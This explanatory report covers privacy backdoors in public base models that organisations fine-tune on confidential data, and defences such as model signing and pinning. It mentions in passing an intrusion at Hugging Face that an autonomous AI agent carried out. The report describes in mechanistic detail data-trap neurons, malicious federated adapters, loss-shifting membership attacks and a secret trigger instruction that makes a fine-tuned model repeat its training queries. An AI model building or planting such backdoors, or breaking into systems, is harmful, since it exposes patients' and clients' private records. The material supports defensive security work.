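# Safeguards for fine-tuning private data on untrusted third-party models

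## What can leak when a downloaded model is fine-tuned on private data

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model on a smaller dataset, usually for one particular task. Most organizations that want a language model adapted to their own material use fine-tuning, because training a model from scratch costs far more than they can afford. They download a base model, a file of trained parameters published by a company, university or individual, and train it further on their contracts, support tickets or medical records. Those records are often confidential, and the finished model can leak some of them. It can leak far more if someone altered the base model for that purpose before the download. Researchers call such an alteration a privacy backdoor.

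A hospital might download an open language model, fine-tune it on its own clinical notes to suggest diagnoses, and offer it to affiliated clinics through an API, an interface that lets other programs send the model text and receive its answers. The hospital has a good reason to fine-tune, because doing so can improve the model's diagnoses. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) carried out the fine-tuning step with a version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, and 10,000 real inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The share of test patients for whom the model's first suggested diagnosis was right rose from 48.6% to 54.8%.

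### What the hospital downloads

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, the weights, and a recipe for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Text enters and leaves as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training the model predicts the tokens of a clinical note, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong the predictions were. The software then computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

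θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

where θₜ stands for the weights after step t, η for the step size and gₜ for the gradient on the batch of notes used in that step. Fine-tuning repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times, often going over the same notes more than once. Each full pass over the data is an epoch.

The recipe is the model code. For common designs, it is part of standard software that the hospital already has, but a publisher with an unusual design ships its own program files alongside the weights. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens on five model hubs, the sites where people upload and download models. Hugging Face, by far the largest of the five, hosted about 2.1 million models, and 1.74% of them came with custom code. That figure understates the exposure, because popular models are much more likely to need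 such code. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face require the user to let the publisher's code run.

Once the user agrees to run that code, it can do anything other programs on the machine can do. Newer file formats for weights hold only numbers and can't run programs, though some older formats can when software opens them. But the weights also determine how the model responds to further training, which is enough for a privacy backdoor.

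### Who could have altered it

The attacker with the fewest resources copies a well-known model, changes the copy and uploads it under a similar name. In May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer (2026) reported such a case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*. The repository's description copied, almost word for word, that of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for removing personal information from text. The Hacker News (2026) also reported the impersonation. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer thinks the count was almost certainly inflated. The attack used a program file that downloaded password-stealing software, and did not involve the weights. A hospital that trained on an isolated machine would have avoided this theft. Still, the case shows how quickly a counterfeit can reach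 users, and a counterfeiter can alter weights as easily as code.

A hijacker instead takes over a genuine publisher's account and replaces the file there, so the hospital downloads the replacement from the correct address and under the correct name. One way to take over an account is to use its access token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Lasso searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed tokens in November 2023 and found 1,681 that still worked. The tokens gave access to accounts at 723 organizations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and those of 655 users carried permission to change files. An intruder inside the hub could gain much the same access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that July, carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent, in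 which the intruder reached several of the company's service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

The publisher itself may also be the attacker. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider that trains a backdoor into its own model before release and later queries products that other people have built on it. Such a provider controls the whole process up to publication. The hospital also has no clean version to compare its download against, because the official file is the one that was tampered with. If a copycat or hijacker had changed the file, an untampered original would still exist somewhere.

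None of these incidents involved weights altered to leak fine-tuning data. The evidence that such weights work comes from researchers who built them and attacked models they had fine-tuned themselves, so it doesn't show how often real attackers use them.

### Why training offline does not contain the data

An isolated machine stops a program from sending the notes out during training. It cannot keep information from the notes out of the weights, because putting it there is the purpose of training. Adding up the steps in the formula above gives the finished weights after T steps:

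θ_T = θ₀ − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

The software computed each of those gradients from the hospital's notes. Anyone who has the public base model θ₀ and the finished model θ_T can subtract one from the other to get the sum of the gradients, up to the step size. Common training methods rescale the steps, which complicates the arithmetic but doesn't remove the information. In an ordinary model, the sum mixes contributions from thousands of notes. A privacy backdoor sets the starting weights so that individual notes can be recovered from the sum, or so that the finished model behaves differently on notes it was trained on, or outputs them when prompted.

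The hospital then takes the finished model, with whatever its weights hold, off the isolated machine and connects it to the API. Li and colleagues at Nanjing University assumed these same conditions for their attack, which uses tampered model code. The model trains without a network connection, and the attacker never sees the trained weights and has only the model's text replies to work from. The attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time in its default setting.

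How much an attacker can do after training depends on the kind of access they have. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) considers an attacker who tampers with the model once, before the victim receives it, and cannot watch the training. Afterwards, the attacker has either white-box access, and can read the finished weights, or black-box access, and can only send inputs and see the outputs. White-box access is possible if the hospital publishes its model, shares the file with a research partner or has it stolen, while the API gives black-box access.

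The output an attacker sees through black-box access varies. In *Privacy Backdoors* by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), the attacker receives the model's numerical scores. The publisher that Zhang and colleagues describe sees only the text of the replies. A hospital that returns only text therefore reveals less per query, but private data can still leak.

### Measuring what leaks

Researchers mostly measure two kinds of leak. One is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Wen and colleagues describe it as a game. The hospital trains its model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or one from outside it. The attacker queries the model and guesses whether the record was in the training set. The attacker can do better than chance because a model usually predicts a record it was trained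 on a little more confidently than a similar record it wasn't trained on.

This leak can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker must already hold the record, or at least a good guess at it. If the hospital trained only on notes from its HIV clinic, for example, anyone who can confirm that a patient's note was in the training set learns the patient's diagnosis.

In data extraction, an attacker recovers the content of the records without needing to have them already. Zhang and colleagues, for example, try to recover the queries in a fine-tuning dataset word for word. For the hospital, a query might be a full description of a patient's symptoms and history.

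Average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference. An attack that reliably identifies twenty patients as part of the training data but can only guess about thousands of others scores close to chance on average, even though it fully exposes those twenty patients' membership. Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. The attacker sets the threshold high enough that only 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged as members, and the true-positive rate is the share of actual members flagged at that threshold.

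Wen and colleagues fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a small language model for medical text, on notes from the research database MIMIC-IV, to which they had added invented patients with rare diseases. The rate was 0.024 with a clean base model and 0.933 with a tampered one. Those rates work out as follows for 1,000 patients whose notes were in the training set and 1,000 whose notes were not.

| Attack | Members correctly accused | Outsiders wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are right |
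|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Clean base model | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| Tampered base model | 933 | 10 | 99% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of members and outsiders. If the attacker instead tests 100,000 people from the region, of whom 1,000 are in the training set, a 1% false-positive rate means wrongly accusing 990 outsiders. The tampered model still exposes 933 members, but only about half of the accusations are right. With the clean model, about one in forty is right. An attacker with a short list of likely patients is therefore much more dangerous than one testing people from the whole region, unless the attack also works at a far lower false-positive rate.

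The experiment had only 75 target records, which the attacker had chosen before tampering with the model, so the exact decimals mean little. The gap between 2% and 93% is far too wide for that imprecision to matter.

### What an untampered model gives away

The Llama model in the Yale study leaked patient information even though nobody had tampered with it. Li and colleagues searched 10,000 of the fine-tuned model's responses with an automatic detector and checked each hit by hand against the patient's notes. They confirmed 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details that privacy rules cover: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

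The researchers deliberately left the identifiers in the notes to see how much the model would retain. A hospital that removes them first should leak less, but it would still miss some. In 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the source notes, the researchers found 30 identifiers that the detector had overlooked. They also found 98 other sensitive details that don't count as identifiers, such as a history of substance use or a death in the family.

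A model can guess some of the text in a clinical note without having seen it, because clinical notes are full of stock phrases. To account for this, the Yale team ran the same test on the model before fine-tuning. Given 500 tokens of input, the original model, which had not trained on the hospital's data, reproduced 30 consecutive tokens from the record in 7.24% of cases, compared with 28.17% after fine-tuning. With only 50 tokens of input, the rate rose from zero to 2.29%.

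Stopping training early is not an easy way to prevent leakage. In a related model already adapted to medicine, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A hospital that chose the most accurate version would therefore get a model that had already memorized some of its training data. *SOFT* (2025), a study of membership inference against fine-tuned language models, likewise found significant leakage after a single epoch when training updated all the weights. After three epochs, some attacks reached an AUC of 0.9. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

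The public base model adds to this ordinary leakage even when it contains nothing malicious. An attacker can download the same file the hospital used and compare its predictions with those of the fine-tuned model. Where the two differ, the hospital's notes are the likely cause. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the risks from such a reference point as nearly unavoidable.

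A leakage figure for a tampered model therefore means little unless it is compared with the figure for a clean model fine-tuned in the same way on the same data. The clean figure varies widely. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the true-positive rate for clean models ranged from 0.024 on clinical notes to 0.242 on simple invented personal details that each appeared ten times in the training data. Extraction figures need the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues scored how closely extracted queries matched real ones and measured 13.4 for an untampered model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 29.8 for a tampered version, so a little under half of the tampered model's score would have been there without a backdoor. Even if a hospital could be sure its base model was clean, it would still have the leakage that the Yale team measured.

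### Four views on protection

Proposals for protecting the hospital's notes take one of four approaches. The first is to check where the model came from, and fine-tune only model files that a known publisher released and nobody has changed since. The second is to inspect the model for signs of tampering before training it on any private data. The third is to limit what training can change or memorize, for example by replacing some of the downloaded weights with random ones or by leaving chosen text out of the training objective. The fourth is to use differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the finished model.

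## How tampered weights capture or expose training examples

Each of these four approaches removes something an attack requires, and the published attacks have different requirements. Some attacks store individual records in the weights and require the attacker to read those weights later. Others make the trained model respond more distinctively to records it was trained on, or train it to repeat those records on request.

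### Storing a record in a single unit

A neural network is built largely from simple units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a further number called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero. Engineers call this kind of unit a ReLU, and its output for an input x is

h = max(0, w·x + b)

Training changes the unit's weights only when it fires, and the change depends directly on the input x. Let g be the incoming gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as h increases. The gradient for the weights is then g times x, and the gradient for the bias is g, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly.

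Suppose the input is x = (0.2, 0.7) and the incoming gradient is 5. The weight gradients are 1.0 and 3.5, and the bias gradient is 5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input, since 1.0/5 = 0.2 and 3.5/5 = 0.7. An attacker who compares the base model with the finished model sees only how far each number moved, but can recover the input from those changes. With a step size of 0.05, the weights move by −0.05 and −0.175 and the bias by −0.25. The step size cancels in the division, which again gives (0.2, 0.7). In a real model, the input might be the pixels of a scan or the numbers that represent a word.

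This doesn't work on an ordinary unit, because many different records activate it and the division returns a blend. The data trap that Feng and Tramèr designed avoids the blending by firing once and then shutting off for good. After the training step on a captured record x̂, the unit's result for any record x, before the cut at zero, is

w·x + b − η g (x̂·x + 1)

The attacker arranges for all inputs to lie between 0 and 1, so the term in brackets is at least 1. If g is positive and large enough, the result falls below zero for every record in the dataset. The unit then outputs zero, receives no further gradient and keeps its stored record until training ends. In the worked example, the amount subtracted is at least 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which would shut off only a unit with a small output. A working trap needs a much larger gradient, which the attacker gets by connecting the unit to the rest of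 the network through a very large weight.

The gradient must also be positive, and this depends partly on luck. Feng and Tramèr assume that the victim is building a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed number of classes, and adds a new final layer with random weights. When a trap fires, its amplified output drowns out everything else, and the model confidently picks the class j whose random link to the trap is strongest. Let a be the amplifying weight, vⱼ the link to the chosen class and v_c the link to the correct class. The incoming gradient is then roughly

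g ≈ a (vⱼ − v_c)

Because vⱼ is the largest link, the gradient is positive whenever the model picks the wrong class, which happens with probability 1 − 1/C for C classes. If the model picks the right class, the gradient is close to zero or negative, so the trap stays open and later records corrupt the data it holds.

An attacker who sets k well-adjusted traps can therefore expect to capture k(1 − 1/C) records, where C is the number of classes. With 64 traps and 10 classes, that is about 58 records. A yes-or-no diagnosis has only two classes, so the same 64 traps would capture about 32.

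The traps also need well-chosen thresholds. Training software handles records in batches and combines their gradients, so a trap that two records activate in the same batch stores a mixture of both. If the threshold is too strict, on the other hand, no record ever activates the trap. The fraction p of records that can activate it should satisfy

1/D < p ≪ 1/B

where D is the number of training records and B the number in a batch. Feng and Tramèr tried this on a small image classifier with 10,000 training images, batches of 64 and p = 0.001. The limits in that case are 0.0001 and about 0.016. Around ten images could activate each trap, and the chance that the first batch to do so contained two of them was only about 3%. Most of the images they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals.

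The gap between the two limits is so wide that an attacker needs only a rough idea of the victim's data. Feng and Tramèr calculated the thresholds from the fine-tuning data itself, but set them loosely to imitate an attacker who estimates them from similar public data. A real attacker, without access to that data, would probably do somewhat worse.

### Capturing whole texts

Modern language models are transformers, networks that pass tokens through a stack of blocks. A simple trap inside a transformer would catch single words from many different texts, so Feng and Tramèr set traps in groups. Each trap in a group responds to one position in the text, and the group responds only to texts whose overall content falls in a narrow range. Usually, either all the traps in a group fire on the same text or none do.

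They built such traps into BERT, an early language model from Google, and ViT, a transformer for images, then fine-tuned BERT to classify short questions and ViT to classify photographs. They recovered questions almost word for word from the fine-tuned weights, sometimes with a few stray tokens at the end, and recognizable grayscale versions of the photographs. They reconstructed dozens of training examples across their experiments.

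The traps left the models less capacity for their task. After fine-tuning, the original image model reached 95.0% test accuracy and the tampered one 82.6%. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could recover the lost accuracy by starting from a larger model. A trap that fails to shut can also produce large gradients that ruin a transformer, so Feng and Tramèr used fewer traps than there were classes and reported only the runs in which the model was not ruined. They argue that a victim whose training failed would presumably try again with other settings.

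These results also depend on how the victim trains. In the transformer experiments, the victim updated every weight using plain gradient descent, the update rule given earlier. The models classified inputs rather than generating text.

In most cases the attacker also needs white-box access to read the stored records. Feng and Tramèr, however, recovered an image from their small classifier through queries alone, by finding the exact input values at which a trap switched on. This took fewer than 10,000 queries, but they had to be able to feed the network any numbers they chose. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who can only type text into a chat service can't do that.

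Black-box access is enough to test whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. The attacker prepares a unit that fires strongly for that record and never for anything else, so training changes the weights connected to the unit only if the record is in the dataset. The attacker then queries the fine-tuned model with the record and checks whether its scores differ from the base model's. Feng and Tramèr describe this test as perfect, though the attacker has to choose the record before releasing the model.

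### Traps in a supplied adapter

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. These update rules keep running averages of past gradients and use them to rescale each step, so a weight's final value reflects a mixture of steps even when the gradients were simple. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroImprint, a trap that works despite this mixing and can be used on models that generate text.

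This attack targets federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to each participant. The participants train it on their own records and send back the weight changes, which the server combines. To save computing power, they often freeze the main model and train only an adapter, a small add-on network that the server supplies. In this attack, a malicious server designs the adapter to expose the participants' records.

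The adapter condenses each text into a single score and gives every storage unit its own narrow range of scores. A custom activation function replaces the ReLU's cutoff at zero and lets a unit fire only when the score falls within its range. Ideally, each text activates one unit that no other text activates during the pass through the data. Adam then mixes no earlier gradients from other texts into that unit's update. The server divides the change in the unit's weights by the change in its bias, as before, and converts the result back into tokens.

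The division is exact with plain gradient descent but only approximate with Adam, because Adam moves all of a unit's weights by about the same amount regardless of gradient size. The example above would come back as roughly (1, 1) instead of (0.2, 0.7). Still, dozens of numbers represent each word, and their signs alone are often enough to identify the word or one close to it.

Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all participants' changes. NeuroImprint gets around this by sending everyone except the victim an adapter whose storage units almost never fire. The sum then contains the victim's stored records and almost nothing from anyone else.

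Shi and colleagues simulated ten participants with 800 records each and gave the adapter 2,000 storage units. The victim made one training pass through its data. Across four language models and four datasets, the server recovered 59% to 79% of the victim's records in nearly every run, and 53% in the lowest. With plain gradient descent, the recovered texts averaged about 0.95 or higher on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning. With AdamW, the averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, and the recovered texts often kept the gist but contained wrong words.

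Collisions between records explain most of the loss. If 800 records fall at random into 2,000 equally likely ranges, about 67% land in a range of their own, which is close to what the researchers measured. To capture more records, a server has to supply more units, which makes the adapter larger. For Llama 3.2, adding 2,000 units took about 200 megabytes, less than 3% of the model's size.

The ranges must also suit the victim's data, so the server needs similar texts to set them. Shi and colleagues prepared the trap with general reading-comprehension questions, while the victim trained on medical questions and answers. The server recovered 25% of the records with plain gradient descent and 47% with AdamW.

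A hospital that downloads a standard model and trains it alone does not meet these conditions. For the attack to work, the hospital would have to accept an adapter with an unusual activation function, supplied by the publisher as model code, and the attacker would have to obtain the adapter after training. A hospital in a shared training project might routinely accept such an adapter and share the trained version.

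### Making training records stand out

An attacker who can only query the finished model cannot read stored records out of its weights, but can still attempt membership inference, which relies on the model being slightly more confident on its training records. Wen and colleagues widen this confidence gap by tampering with the model before its release.

Their attacker starts with a list of target records and wants to find out later which of them the victim used. For language models, the attacker trains the base model to minimize

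α · L_ordinary + (1 − α) · L_target

where L_ordinary is the average loss on ordinary text, L_target the average loss on the target records, and α a number between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the model useful, and the second makes it memorize every record on the list. Wen and colleagues set α to 0.75 in their main language-model experiments.

When the victim then fine-tunes the model, it trains again on any listed record in the private dataset, so the loss on that record stays low. The model partly forgets the listed records that are not in the dataset, and their loss rises. The attacker queries the model with each listed record and looks for this difference in loss.

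For CLIP, a model that links images and text, the researchers put a minus sign before the second term. The tampered model starts with a very high loss on the target images, and fine-tuning lowers it only for the images the victim uses. This worked less well on language models, possibly because they cannot reach such high losses.

For their main language test, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned clean and tampered versions of GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, on Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 records of personal details, each repeated ten times. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 0.049 for the clean version and 0.874 for the tampered one. Repetition does not explain the difference, because both versions were trained on the same repeated records. After fine-tuning, both predicted ordinary text equally well. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, tampering with CLIP raised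 the rate from 0.188 to 0.503.

The attacker's list can be incomplete, since the rate was still 0.664 for records of the same kind that were not on it. Someone who knows the usual form of a hospital's records could therefore prepare a model with some examples and later test for patients who were not among them.

*PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses no list and relies instead on the order in which a model learns. Early in fine-tuning, a model mostly picks up patterns that many records share, such as the layout and vocabulary of clinical notes. Once it has learned those, it improves mainly by memorizing individual records. The attacker trains the model on similar data before releasing it, so that the victim's fine-tuning starts close to the memorization stage.

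Whether this head start helps the attacker depends on when the victim stops training. If the victim trains for a fixed number of epochs, more of those epochs go into memorization. If the victim stops as soon as the model reaches a certain score on test data, a head start would mean fewer passes over the private records and probably less leakage. For that case, Liu and colleagues weaken the model instead, so that it needs more passes over the records to reach the same score. The attacker can influence the victim's choice by recommending a stopping rule or a fine-tuning method in the model's documentation.

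Liu and colleagues tested the head start on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with three datasets. The victim trained only small adapters for 20 epochs. The table shows the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Private data | Clean GPT-2 | GPT-2 with a head start |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 8.5% | 16.2% |
| PubMed medical texts | 11.5% | 92.3% |
| Penn Treebank | 16.6% | 96.9% |

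In both columns, the attacker used similar data to judge how predictable each record was to begin with, so the difference comes from the base model. The gain on the emails is modest. The attack also adds little when the clean model already leaks heavily. When the victim instead trained all of GPT-2's weights for 20 epochs, the clean model's rate on the PubMed texts was 90%.

The basic version of this tampering is just extra training on text like the victim's. Honest publishers do the same when they adapt a model to medicine, so a medical model published in good faith could leak more of a hospital's notes than a general one would. The tampered model also performs better, which gives the victim a reason to choose it. After fine-tuning, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on held-out Enron emails was 17.2, compared with 19.8 for the clean model.

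### Training the model to repeat its queries

Zhang and colleagues show that even an attacker who sees only the text of the replies can recover records in bulk. Their attack exploits the way chat models learn from examples, each of which consists of a user's query and the assistant's reply, separated by markers. Some widely used training software, including Hugging Face's TRL library, computes the loss on both parts by default, so the fine-tuned model learns to predict the queries as well, even though it only needs to write replies.

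For the hospital, this means the model memorizes the patient's history, the most sensitive part of each example. An outsider cannot easily extract it, because a chat service returns only what the model writes as the assistant, and the model does not normally write users' queries in that role.

A malicious publisher can tamper with a model before release so that it later exposes a victim's fine-tuning data. The publisher trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating queries from its training data. The publisher has only its own queries to train on, but the model learns a general association between the instruction and whatever queries it was trained on. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it output the victim's queries.

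To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared two probability distributions for text that begins with "Please". One described what the model would write in response to the secret instruction, and the other described what it had learned about users' queries. They measured the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The gap was 0.61 for the clean model and 0.11 for the tampered one.

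The experiments tested the attack on four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples for five epochs. The publisher's own data had almost no queries in common with the private data. The secret instruction includes the first word of the query the attacker wants, so the attacker has to guess how the private queries begin. This was easy to do from public data, where the 50 most common opening words covered 88.5% of the private queries in a dataset of general instructions and 96.4% in one with many questions about finance.

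Under these conditions the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. In an ideal case, where the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries started with it, this rose to 94.9% for the largest model. In a smaller test with 15,000 replies, the same instruction extracted 39.6% of the queries from the tampered version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 5.0% from a clean version.

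The high recovery rates required many requests. The attacker collected 2,000 replies for each opening word and tried up to 300 words, or up to 600,000 replies for 5,000 records. The ideal case took about a million replies. With the 50 most common words, or at most 100,000 replies, the attacker still recovered more than half the queries in many of the tests. A service used by a few clinics would not normally receive that much traffic.

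Many of the replies are also invented or contain mistakes, and the attacker has no list of real queries to check them against. A query that appears repeatedly is more likely to be real, since the model tends to produce memorized queries more often than invented ones. The publisher also trains the model to decline when no query in its training data begins with the requested word, which helps to rule out wrong guesses.

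The publisher also has to find the product. Developers often name the base model they used. If they don't, the publisher can recognize its model by a second hidden response that it added before release. In tests on two fine-tuned models, this response appeared in 99% and 81% of attempts, and it never appeared in models to which it hadn't been added.

### What each attack needs

The attacks by Wen et al., Liu et al. and Zhang et al. worked to some degree under LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so they don't depend on any particular weight being trainable. However, Zhang et al.'s attack failed when the victim left the queries out of the loss. In the table, "similar data" means records of the same general kind as the victim's, which the attacker can collect without access to the victim's own.

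| Attack | Access after training | Weights that must be trainable | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data traps (Feng and Tramèr) | White-box; black-box for membership tests and very small networks | The trap units | Rough statistics from similar data; the exact record for a membership test |
| NeuroImprint (Shi and colleagues) | The combined weight changes that participants send to the server | The storage layer of the supplied adapter, in full | Similar data |
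| Shifted loss on target records (Wen and colleagues) | Black-box, with numerical scores | None in particular | Target records, or others of the same kind, and some ordinary data |
| PreCurious (Liu and colleagues) | Black-box, with the loss on chosen texts | None in particular | Similar data and the victim's likely stopping rule |
| Trained recall of queries (Zhang and colleagues) | Black-box, text replies only | None in particular, but the loss must cover the queries | Common opening words, from public data |

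## The case for verifying where a model came from

Nobody can read through several billion weights and notice that a few hundred of them form a data trap, but a computer can quickly check whether a file has changed since its publisher released it. This difference is the basis of the case for checking a model's origin first, which Google makes in support of a model-signing tool it built with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Google describes a model as an "uninspectable" collection of weights, sometimes with code attached, and concludes that publishers should sign a model when they train it and users should verify the signature every time they use the model.

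This check detects any backdoor that changes the model's weights, even if the hospital doesn't know how it works. That includes data traps, shifted losses, trained recall of queries and methods that nobody has published yet. The check doesn't alter the model or the training, so the hospital loses no accuracy. But the hospital has to trust the publisher. Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training systems, and a valid signature can't show whether the publisher tampered with the model before signing it.

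### From a folder of files to a signature

A downloaded model is a folder that usually holds several weight files, a configuration file that names the design and its dimensions, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and sometimes model code. The signing tool first computes a cryptographic hash of each file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight unpredictably changes about half of those bits. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a tampered file with the same hash as the original by trial and error, and nobody has published a practical shortcut.

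The tool then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path p with the hash H(f) of its contents:

M = { (p₁, H(f₁)), (p₂, H(f₂)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ)) }

The publisher signs the list M with a private key k to produce a signature s = Sign(k, M). Anyone with the matching public key can check that s belongs to M, but only someone with k can produce s. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that keeps the list and the signature together in one separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. A single signature covers the whole list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that separate signatures would let people mix files that don't belong together, and each file would still pass its own check.

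The hospital also has to know whose key it is. A publisher can announce a public key and keep the private one secret for years, but anyone who copies the private key can sign in the publisher's name until someone notices. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services for open-source software, uses short-lived keys instead. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* sets out the steps for a model. The publisher's training system logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's own login service, and receives a token. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a fresh public key to that identity. The training system signs the manifest and deletes the private key.

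A hospital might verify the model a year later, so it needs evidence that the publisher signed within those ten minutes. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, and proof of that entry comes with the model. A publisher can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. If an attacker signed a special version for one hospital, the log would contain a record of it. Google says this prevents anyone from giving different users different versions, but it helps only if somebody reads the log.

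Before training, the hospital recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest. It also checks the manifest's signature, the log entry, and the identity in the certificate. It should run all these checks on the isolated machine, after someone has copied the files there. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that a hub's security doesn't extend to mirrors, company proxies, re-hosted copies or files that someone carries to an offline machine. A signature still works in these cases because it depends on the contents of the files, not on the site they came from.

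### When someone swaps a weight file

Suppose a hijacker replaces the second of a model's four weight files with a version that contains data traps. If the hijacker leaves the manifest unchanged, the new file's hash doesn't match the one listed there, and verification fails. If the hijacker adds the new hash to the manifest, the publisher's signature no longer matches the manifest, and verification also fails. The hijacker can still sign the altered manifest under their own identity, since anyone can sign any model that way.

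That new signature is valid, so the hospital has to decide in advance which identity it will accept. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models include a command that accepts a signature only from one named IBM account, confirmed by IBM's own login service. A hospital should get the account name from somewhere other than the model page, because a hijacker could edit that page too.

Red Hat demonstrates signature verification on a copy of Granite 3.2. The user signs the downloaded folder, verifies it, deletes the configuration file and verifies it again. The second check fails with a signature mismatch. A swapped weight file would fail the same check.

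The software that does the checking can have flaws of its own. In Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, the security firm describes one that it reported to Sigstore's maintainers on November 22, 2026. It concerned Ed25519, a signature scheme that Sigstore supports. To check a signature (R, S) against a public key A, the software tests whether

S·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point on a curve and h is a number computed from the signed message, R and A. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero. With that key the last term vanishes, and the message vanishes with it, so a single fixed signature is valid for every possible file. A timestamp obtained for that signature while the certificate was valid also remained usable. An attacker who had stolen one login token could therefore have signed tampered models in the publisher's name indefinitely. The maintainers released fixes the same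 day, but a hospital with an old version of the verification software could still accept a forgery.

### Checksums and pinned versions

Models without a signature can be checked more simply by comparing checksums, which Wen and colleagues recommend as a short-term measure. The publisher posts the file's hash as a checksum, and the hospital computes its own and compares the two. This catches a damaged download or an altered copy on another site. But a hijacker who can replace a file on the model page can usually replace a checksum posted there too. Comparing checksums also doesn't expose a copycat, whose checksum matches the copycat's own file.

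Pinning means asking the hub for one exact version of a model instead of the latest. Hugging Face stores models with Git, a version-control system that gives every version an identifier computed from its contents. A hospital that specifies the identifier keeps getting the same files even if a hijacker later uploads others. Siddiq and colleagues recommend pinning, though they found that developers often confuse it with the separate setting that allows a model's code to run. Pinning can't help if the first download was already bad. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored hash shows whether the files have changed since the user stored it, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes".

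| Situation | Checksum from the model page | Pinned version | Signature from an expected identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file on a mirror or on the way to the isolated machine | Catches it | Catches it if the hospital recomputes the hashes | Catches it |
| A hijacker replaces a file after the hospital has pinned its version | Misses it if the hijacker changes the checksum too | The hospital keeps the old file | Catches it unless the hijacker can sign as the publisher |
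| A hijacker replaces a file before the hospital's first download | Misses it if the hijacker changes the checksum too | Misses it | Catches it unless the hijacker can sign as the publisher |
| A copycat uploads an altered model under a similar name | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the hospital knows the real publisher's identity |

A signature protects against a hijacker only if being able to upload a release doesn't also mean being able to sign it. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains this for sites that distribute ordinary software packages. If the site signs whatever arrives, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Some projects instead attach a signed record of where each release came from. After intruders compromised the Ultralytics package in December 2024, investigators used these records to distinguish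 two groups of malicious releases. Those uploaded with a leaked token had no record, while an earlier batch had valid records because it came out of the project's own release process.

### Who signs, and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing tool that April in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and the OpenSSF specification followed in June. The signed models in NVIDIA's catalog include an edition of Meta's Llama 3.1. Because the signature is NVIDIA's, a hospital can confirm that it has the files NVIDIA published, but it must trust NVIDIA that they match Meta's.

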